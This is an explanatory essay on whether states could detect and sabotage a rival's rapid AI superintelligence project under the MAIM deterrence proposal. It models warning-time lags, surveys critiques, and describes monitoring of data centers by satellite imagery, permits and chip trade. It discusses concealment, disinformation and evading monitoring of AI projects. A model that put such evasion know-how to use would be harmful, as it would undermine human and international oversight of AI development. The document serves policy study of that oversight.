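# Warning time and the speed of a dangerous AI project: can rivals detect one and respond before it finishes?

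## What warning time means for an AI project

In military affairs, warning time is the time between a state noticing that a rival is preparing something dangerous and the danger arriving. The idea also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A government that believed a rival was building an AI system powerful enough to upset the balance between them would want to stop the project. It would have to notice the project, understand it, choose a response and carry it out before the rival finished. Whether it could do so depends on how fast governments and AI projects move. The speed of AI projects is harder to predict, because AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors.

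### Training runs, automated research and the fear of a lead

Companies make modern AI systems mainly by training them. Thousands of specialised chips in a data center process very large amounts of text and other data, and adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable systems of its day, has usually taken months. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, in 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027.

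Nine months is a poor guide to the length of a whole project, though. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final run is only the last step. A company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains models that it never releases. This earlier work takes most of the computing power used for research and development, so a project can last much longer than its final run. A project can also be much shorter than past projects of the same size, because computing power has grown so quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta had the capacity for 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

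Automated research could shorten the schedule further. People still direct much of the work of designing experiments and judging results. If AI systems did all of it, each generation could speed up the making of the next. This process is called intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research companies already do. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task) at months to years. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could be days to weeks.

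A rival's superintelligence project alarms states because it might give the rival a permanent lead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it, and can then undermine its rivals' security, or loses control of it and endangers every state. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether one country could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. But governments act on what their leaders fear, so fear of a decisive lead can cause a confrontation even if the lead would have been modest.

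### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on that fear. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A deterring state's red line is the activity it says will trigger its response, and the proposal's main candidate is intelligence recursion.

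The threats escalate from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja consider them feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most laboratories guard their information poorly. Under the proposal, states would also agree on how they would escalate, make their AI infrastructure more transparent and build data centers away from cities, so that a strike on one would be less likely to widen into a war. Critics dispute whether any of this would deter a determined state.

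MAIM cannot work unless rivals can see each other's progress. A state that sees too little may miss the project it most needs to stop, or attack one that poses no threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) illustrates the second mistake with American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when the chips were meant for a national cloud computing service. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect this kind of standoff to stay stable only while states can clearly see rival projects and are able to sabotage them. They think both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They add that security must keep AI systems out of the hands of terrorists but still be weak enough for foreign governments to look in.

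### The lags and the response margin

A capability dash is a deliberate, rapid effort by a state or company to reach a decisive level of AI capability before rivals can stop it. Let D be its length, from start to completion. Four delays separate the start of the dash from an effective response:

- The detection lag runs from the start of the dash to the first sign of it that a rival's analysts notice.
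- The assessment lag runs from that first sign to a judgment firm enough to put before political leaders.
- The decision lag runs from that judgment to an order to act.
- The action lag runs from the order until the action slows or stops the project.

The response succeeds only if

detection lag + assessment lag + decision lag + action lag < D.

Warning time is the time left in the dash after analysts notice it, or D minus the detection lag. The response margin is the warning time minus the other three lags. If the margin is negative, the response comes too late.

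The condition is an old one, applied here to AI. Mallory observes in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* that, for any deterrent threat, the deterring side must avoid surprise and have time to carry out the threat before the aggressor presents it with an accomplished fact. Arms control has versions of the same condition, including one based on breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability from the position an agreement allows it. Breakout time became a yardstick for the Iran nuclear deal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) sets out a similar inequality for a pause in AI development.

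Suppose the four lags are 4, 2, 3 and 1 months, ten months in all. These numbers are made up only to show how the parts combine.

| Event | Months since the dash began | Months left in an 18-month dash | Months left in a 6-month dash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts notice the first sign | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Leaders receive a firm judgment | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Leaders order a response | 9 | 9 | −3 |
| The response takes effect | 10 | 8 | −4 |

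The government has 14 months of warning against the 18-month dash and a margin of 8 months, so it could spend half a year arguing and still act in time. With the 6-month dash, it has 2 months of warning and a margin of minus 4 months, and its leaders would hear of the dash on the day the rival completed it.

Better surveillance alone could not give rivals time to spare in the second case. Even if analysts noticed the dash on its first day, the other three lags would still add up to six months, leaving no margin. When a dash is short enough, the time governments spend judging and deciding matters more than what their satellites and spies can see.

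The sum assumes that each of the four steps starts only when the previous one ends, which is probably too pessimistic. Military planners can prepare options while analysts are still arguing, and can do much of the work years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja note that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's job, even when the stakes are low. A government can also delay the project with a limited attack. If an early cyberattack set the 6-month dash back by five months, D would become 11 months, and the full response in month 10 would arrive a month before the dash ended.

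But a government that attacks early has less evidence to act on. In the example, the first sign comes in month 4 and the firm judgment in month 6, so a government that strikes in month 5 is acting on a suspicion. Shortening the assessment lag always creates this problem unless the evidence improves. A government that waits for certainty risks missing the dash, but if it acts sooner, it will sometimes sabotage a harmless project and face retaliation.

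### Warning before the dash begins

So far we have counted time from the start of the dash. But developers of a large AI project must first buy land, pour concrete, connect power and install chips, and some of this preparation is hard to hide. Outsiders already follow it well enough to forecast computing capacity. In December 2025, for example, Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027.

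If analysts spot the preparation for a dash, the detection lag can be negative. Suppose the rival in the 6-month example must first spend 12 months building a data center. Analysts notice the construction after four months, which is eight months before the dash begins. If the other lags are unchanged, the response takes effect two months before the dash would have started, and the margin is 8 months instead of minus 4. The construction time has the same effect on the margin as lengthening the dash to 18 months.

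That result depends on the argument's weakest assumption, that two months of study are enough to establish what the building is for. A data center being built for a dash looks much like one being built to sell cloud services. If analysts cannot give leaders a firm judgment until a month into the dash, the assessment lag grows from two months to nine and uses up most of the early warning. The response then takes effect in month 5 of the dash, and the margin shrinks to one month.

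Not every dash needs new construction. A company or state that already owns a large data center can switch it from serving customers to training or automated research. Rivals watching building sites would see nothing new, because the center was built openly for ordinary commercial use, perhaps years earlier. The research that comes before a final training run lengthens the project, which gives rivals more time to respond, but from outside it may be hard to distinguish from the experiments that every AI developer runs all the time. Construction therefore gives the most useful warning when a dash needs far more computing power than the company or state behind it already has.

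### Denial, punishment and belief

A positive margin means that a state could stop a dash, while deterrence means keeping the rival from starting one. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, describes two ways to deter an adversary. A state can convince the adversary that it will not achieve its goal, or threaten so much harm that even successful aggression would not seem worth it. Strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work.

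Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment. A state that can retaliate after an attack does not have to stop the attack, so it can respond slowly. MAIM relies mostly on denial. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that it does not depend on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. A threat of denial expires when the dash ends, so it depends heavily on the response margin. Rivals could still impose sanctions or drop bombs afterwards, but this may not work against a truly decisive capability, because the winner could be strong enough to block or withstand the punishment. If the capability is less than decisive, punishment keeps some of its force.

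A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of threat combine. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of the would-be dasher, that it finishes before the response takes effect. Let V be the value it sets on success, C the cost of trying and K the further harm it suffers if rivals stop it. A dash looks worthwhile when

pV > C + (1 − p)K.

If V is 100, C is 10 and K is zero, a dash is worth trying when its chance of success is above 10%. Raising K to 50 lifts that threshold to 40%. Now suppose the would-be dasher thinks its rival's four lags might add up to 6, 10 or 14 months, each equally likely. Against a 12-month dash, the rival has an average margin of 2 months, but in one case out of three it responds too late. A one-in-three chance of success makes the dash worth trying without the punishment but not with it. A state that relies on denial alone therefore needs a margin that looks safe even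 when its government responds slowly.

Deterrence depends on what the would-be dasher believes about each quantity in that calculation. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, deterrence works through the harm the target expects to suffer and how likely it thinks that harm is, and it can fail if the two sides judge either one differently. In the 18-month dash, the true margin is 8 months. If the dasher believes it can keep its project secret for 13 months instead of 4, it will calculate a margin of minus 1 month and may go ahead. The response would still arrive in time to stop the project, but deterrence would have failed, and the result would be a sabotage campaign and perhaps a war. Conversely, a slow government may deter a dash it could never have stopped if its rivals believe it is quick.

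History gives some reason to expect such errors. Jervis recounts that Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war and then a settlement. A government planning a dash could likewise accept that its rivals would notice and still count on them to hesitate. The deterring side is often poorly placed to correct the mistake, since statesmen tend to assume that others understand their intentions and seldom check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the point to MAIM, which can work only if the key stakeholders already believe in it, and there may always be someone who is unaware of the threat.

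If the deterring state's leaders conclude that they could never respond in time once a dash had begun, they may decide to strike before one starts. The essay in AI Frontiers describes a possible feedback loop in which each side comes to expect the other's attack and sees an advantage in going first. A state can try to ease tensions by showing its rival how quickly it would detect a dash and act, but doing so also shows the rival what to hide.

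## Arguments from deterrence theory about how much warning is needed

Dan Hendrycks summarised the case for MAIM in a post on X in early 2025, writing that an intelligence recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". MAIM works only if a recursion lasts long enough, rivals recognise it while it is running, and sabotage stops it. If a recursion takes six months and rivals recognise it in the fifth, they may not have enough time left to sabotage it.

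The fuller defense that Hendrycks and Khoja published that September depends less on how long a recursion lasts. They still expect it to take months to years, but they say that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use earlier red lines with wider safety margins. To succeed, they say, MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system that is easier to verify. A rival that races anyway must spend money and effort protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses every demand for openness, other governments learn something about its intentions.

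Hendrycks and Khoja think many of the dangers their critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that rivals would know little about each other's progress and fear sudden breakthroughs whether or not anyone had adopted a doctrine of sabotage. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it leaves open whether a rival could respond in time.

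### A red line close to the finish

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is an early critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It takes seven conditions for successful deterrence from the general literature. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and it must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about gains and losses.

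Automated research meets the condition about the rival's path fairly well, since Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance. But MAIM would allow a company to run thousands of AI agents that write ordinary commercial software, and the company could begin a recursion by giving many of the same agents a different task. MIRI calls this an extremely short "breakout" distance between acceptable use and a decisive advantage, and doubts that any government could monitor closely enough or respond fast enough.

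With the ten months of made-up lags from the earlier example, rivals would respond with 14 months to spare in a two-year recursion, but 7 months too late in a three-month one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their range of "months to years" gives rivals plenty of time. That is true of the upper part of the range, but for the lower part they would need to show that governments can complete all four steps in a few months.

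A state could instead draw the line at the capabilities that make a recursion possible. MIRI sees several problems with this. AI systems tend to improve broadly, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also extend a finished model's abilities with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. Even developers find all this hard to follow, and a foreign government would have to do it from a distance.

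### Salami-slicing

Suppose fully automating a company's research is forbidden, and AI systems do half of that research this spring, 60% by autumn and 70% the following spring. A rival that waits for 100% has probably waited too long, but if it attacks at 70%, it has to explain why it put up with 60%. Strategists call this salami-slicing, which means advancing in steps so small that no single one seems worth a fight. MIRI thinks AI progress already works this way, because the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise the same objection.

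Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Rivals can also clarify their limits by talking. If that fails, they can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO member shoots it down, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

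These examples show that a vague threat can keep a cautious rival at a distance, but they are less useful on timing. NATO can usually correct its misjudgment of one incursion at the next, whereas a state that misjudges a recursion by a few months may get no second chance. Vagueness can also lengthen the assessment and decision lags, because officials have to argue about what their own red line means while the dash is under way.

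A government could avoid some of this delay by staying vague in public and agreeing on a definite trigger in private. Its analysts would then know what to look for, and its leaders would have settled part of the argument in advance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends work of this sort in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper urges the United States to track key performance thresholds and the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. It also proposes an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

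Hendrycks and Khoja count on gradual escalation for stability, but using sabotage to send messages requires extra warning time. Each act has to take effect, and the rival has to understand it and decide what to do. If the rival needed 18 months to finish its project, a state could start with a minor cyberattack and still have time for several stronger measures, but if the rival needed only three months, the state might have to start with some of the strongest measures, which carry the greatest risk of war.

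In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND Corporation analyst Michael Mazarr draws a much calmer conclusion from gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need validation, and products would still need to be manufactured. No single moment would then give one country absolute hegemony, so the lack of a clear trigger would matter less.

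The disagreement is about whether a short lead in time stays a small lead in capability. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, points out that states should worry about the gap in capability, and that the same gap in time can become a much larger gap in capability when progress accelerates. At the ordinary pace, a six-month lead is worth six months of progress. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, the same lead is worth five years of progress. Mazarr's argument is persuasive if progress doesn't accelerate, but MAIM was proposed mainly out of concern about a world in which it does.

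Delaney thinks MAIM could work if takeoff is neither too fast nor too slow. In a very fast takeoff, China may not notice an American project in time, while a very slow one may never give the United States a decisive lead, leaving China no reason to attack. He thinks a takeoff of months to years probably gives China time to respond. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would set American development back by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen, although each step is more likely than not.

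### Recognising the moment

Wildeford and Delaney compare an AI project with a missile launch. A state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming in time to react and recognize them for what they are. An AI project, by contrast, might run in a concealed data center or across many sites. Even if it ran in the open, a rival might be unable to tell how dangerous the system was.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM does not require a state to know who attacked it, for example, because a sabotaged project suffers the same delay whoever sabotaged it. Their objection holds for attribution but is weaker for visibility, because a state can retaliate after an attack but can sabotage a project only before it finishes. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney accepts that poor visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence,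 but considers this a problem for later because laboratories still have terrible security and there are few frontier data centers.

Iskander Rehman, who worked on the subject at RAND, doubts that rivals would recognise the threshold even with good intelligence. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he contrasts superintelligence with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that collected radioactive material from the explosion, yet some senior American officials would not believe the result until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no comparable means of detection for AI. He thinks neither side is likely to know exactly when a recursion has properly begun, and that governments may accept what has happened only slowly and in stages. His argument bears mainly on the assessment lag. Spies could report the right facts in the first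 week, and officials could still take months to agree on what they meant.

Progress may also come in bursts. Jason Ross Arnold argues in his AI Frontiers essay on observability that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what was happening. Counting chips and data centers might not reveal it, because the breakthrough could be a better algorithm, a new design or a more efficient way to learn from data, as the surprise over the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggested. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, at least a dozen in the United States alone. And a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower.

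Delaney thinks a sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been so steady. But a steady trend is weak evidence about a recursion, which matters because it could break the trend. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sudden breakthroughs and poor visibility make conflict more likely. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand mutual inspection and other kinds of transparency.

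MIRI considers that remedy circular, because a state is supposed to obtain transparency by threatening to attack if its rival crosses the line, but it needs transparency to know when the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly avoid this problem, since they expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and develop into verification later. The circularity then matters only if espionage stops working before inspections begin. That could happen, because the more seriously companies and governments take MAIM, the more reason they have to improve their security.

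### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Even a timely response may not stop a project. MIRI expects most sabotage to delay one. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machines under different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. Missiles would also have to hit many targets. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

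Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply chains for AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Blocking them would seriously threaten a project that is still buying chips. It would do little to stop a recursion running on chips that a company has already installed, so it works best well before the recursion begins.

Rehman, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Karl Mueller argue that even a credible threat might fail to deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up out of fear or goes ahead and suffers sabotage, but going ahead at least gives it a chance of success. In the terms used earlier, K, the further harm that a failed dasher suffers, is close to zero. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes can prevent it. A would-be dasher that expects its rivals to respond slowly therefore has a reason to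 go faster.

### Waiting or striking

Arnold describes a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough and must either wait for clearer evidence or attack on suspicion. How bad this choice is depends on the response margin.

Let q be the government's estimate of the chance that the project is a real dash. Let r be the chance that a response will still arrive in time if the government waits for firm evidence. An attack costs W, including the risk of escalation, and a successful dash costs L. Suppose for the moment that a timely attack always works. Attacking now costs W. Waiting costs nothing if the project is harmless. If the project is a dash, waiting costs W when the response is in time and L when it is not. Attacking now is the cheaper choice when

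q[rW + (1 − r)L] > W.

If L is 100, the government should attack at once only when q is above the figure in the table. The numbers are again invented.

| Chance that a later response is in time (r) | Cheap attack (W = 20) | Costly attack (W = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | Never |
| 90% | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 0% | 20% | 60% |

A government with time to spare can wait until it is sure the project is dangerous. One that expects to be too late has reason to launch a cyberattack even if it thinks there is an almost 80% chance that the project is harmless. Rehman, Mazarr and Mueller warned of this, writing that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Cyberattacks would be the first danger because they are the cheapest form of attack.

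A government has less reason to attack hastily if it doubts that sabotage will work. If an attack works only half the time and waiting means certain failure, the government must be 40% sure that a dash is under way, rather than 20%, before the attack with the smaller downside is worth making. The attack with the larger downside is then never worth making, even when the government is certain of a dash. The rival can do the same calculation and will conclude that the threat to bomb its data centers is probably a bluff.

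Nuclear rivals can usually afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows why. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the fixed cost of the attempt. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 if π is 90%, and more than 9,100 if π is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low, so both sides are safer if they wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting offers no such safety. If the leader controls its AGI, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control, both suffer the full cost.

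That result depends on the assumption of complete domination. James Fearon, a political scientist cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Delaney also thinks that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable an arsenal. If so, a state that lost the race would still have a powerful means of retaliation, so L would be smaller and the government would need stronger evidence before it attacked.

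Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may also be unable to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think war would be especially likely if a state could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's AI. Better visibility would thus reduce attacks on harmless projects, but it could make an attack on a real dash for superintelligence more likely.

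Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They find it more likely that a state would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the loser of a race might have to fear an attack from the winner as soon as the race ended, which would give it another reason to act early.

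### Giving up the threat of sabotage

A government that expects to act too late, and is unwilling to attack on suspicion, could stop relying on sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, avoid falling far behind in AI, and prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Both proposals borrow from the Cold War, when each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

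The response margin matters much less under such a strategy, because the state relies on punishment instead of denial. But if superintelligence is as decisive as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, resilience would fail when the state needed it, and it would be too late to go back to sabotage.

The two approaches also conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of American AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and would treat a refusal to negotiate or be transparent as a sign of hostile intent. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China still thought in terms of MAIM, Chinese analysts could mistake American precautions for preparations to rush a dangerous AI project to completion.

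### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires, to prevent advanced AI development altogether. This partly resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for an international moratorium and said that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

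Suppose a recursion would take 3 months, gathering the chips for it would take 12 months before that, and the lags total 10 months. The margin is minus 7 months if time is counted from the start of the recursion, and plus 5 if it is counted from when the rival begins to gather the chips. A limit on computing power would probably also shorten the assessment lag, because analysts would only have to show that a data center exceeded the limit, whatever it was for.

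But the limit would also stop harmless projects. The same chips can run medical research, commercial software and a recursion, so a state that accepted the limit would lose some of the benefits of the harmless uses. MIRI acknowledges that its proposal would delay benefits from advanced AI, but doesn't estimate how much they are worth. If L is 100 and the limit lowers the yearly chance of a successful dash by two percentage points, the limit is worth accepting as long as the lost benefits are no more than 2 a year. Someone who thinks a decisive dash is likely will readily accept that loss, while Mazarr, who expects slow and uneven progress, would have little reason to.

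An early line also makes the threat harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centers as completely unacceptable. A government would have to convince its rival that it was willing to bomb a building that might not endanger anyone for a year or more. Hendrycks and Khoja think such norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they don't, an earlier line gives the government more time to act but makes it less willing to do so.

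Setting the limit would be difficult too. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same number of chips, so the limit would have to fall over time. Companies also already own very large data centers. A limit above their present capacity might let them carry out a recursion without giving rivals early warning, while a lower limit would force them to dismantle or idle equipment worth billions of dollars.

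The defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney suggests threatening only projects that try to build large underground data centers. Most companies have no commercial reason to build underground, so a ban would do society little harm, and the excavation would give early warning because it would begin long before the first chip arrived. But watching for excavation would give no warning of a recursion in an ordinary data center above ground.

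## Observation from a distance: satellite images, power use and trade records

An early red line gives a government more time only if the government can see when its rival reaches that line. Without an agreement, that depends on unilateral monitoring, meaning monitoring without the rival's consent. Intelligence agencies keep most of this work secret, but private researchers now track AI data centers with commercial satellite images and public records, and they publish enough detail to show how long each step takes.

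### From bare land to a chip count

Analysts usually know roughly where to look before they open a satellite image. Epoch AI finds most of the sites in its database of AI data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older databases, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

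Construction then follows a fairly regular order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install cooling and electrical equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on can show where the rows of servers will stand.

A finished data center looks much like a warehouse from above, but three features together set it apart. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or beside the walls, backup generators line the building, and an electrical substation stands nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, so analysts look for the cables coming out of it.

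The cooling units also indicate the building's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers count the units and fans, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). Calculating the capacity from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 MW.

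Most estimates are rougher, and the researchers expect 80% of their IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated power use at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

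Images cannot show which chips are inside a data center, so the researchers infer the type from estimates of who bought which chips and when. They then estimate computing capacity by dividing the IT power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment use. They express the result in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

By December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the figure for November 2025 at 15%. Much of the remaining capacity may be easy to see but not yet included, since the researchers generally leave out sites that opened before 2024 and give priority to large ones.

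### Announcements, permits and chip purchases

Companies often announce their data centers, but the dates they give can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth. The following April it said that the steel structures were complete, but images showed unfinished foundations that month and steel frames nearing completion only in August. Khazna had also moved the expected completion from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, so an analyst who trusted the first date would have expected the site to open more than a year before the revised one.

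Permits are usually a more reliable guide to a developer's plans. Backup generators burn diesel, so American developers normally need an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Images can then show whether the developer kept to the permit. At the Colossus data center in Memphis, built by xAI (now part of SpaceX), aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15.

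Foreign analysts find fewer such records in China. *Design Studio*, in which students mapped a cluster of data centers in Zhangjiakou, reports that areas around the buildings were blurred on global map services and that some Chinese websites would not open from abroad. China has an easier task in the United States, where many permits are online. It also has capable commercial satellites. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Chinese company under American sanctions published images of the two companies' headquarters and called them routine satellite news.

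Chip purchases can give warning because chips take months to go from sale to use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments use customs data to track key components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using the records of companies that supply other specialised data center equipment. But buyers can hide behind intermediaries. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100 chips. Customs data also miss chips that are made and used in the same country.

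### How long construction takes

Of the signs visible in satellite images, construction gives the longest warning. Epoch AI has measured construction times for a group of large American sites that host AI training, including projects by Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. For each site, it calculates the time from the first visible clearing or building work to the first sign that the site has power and is running, and from then until the whole facility can draw 1 GW.

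Gigawatt-scale data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. The fastest builds matter more to a government worried that a rival might rush its project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build takes 12 months and the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months.

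The data leave a good deal of room for error. The time to first power is partly an assumption, because when the researchers have no direct evidence of it, they assume that it comes 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Permits and images also arrive irregularly, so a site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW when the researchers first record it as passing 1 GW. The sample consists of well-known American projects whose owners had little reason to hide them.

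The made-up lags in the earlier example add up to ten months, so a response would take effect two months before a 12-month build was finished. If the build took only 4 months, analysts would notice the first sign on the day the data center opened. A developer can also begin a dash in the first building with power while construction continues on the rest of the campus, so the time to first power is the safer measure of how much warning construction gives.

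### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows what outsiders can learn about a large Chinese facility. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built it in three zones near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. Each zone contains nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. Epoch AI's model, applied to the cooling equipment of these four buildings, gave an estimated IT power capacity of 286 MW.

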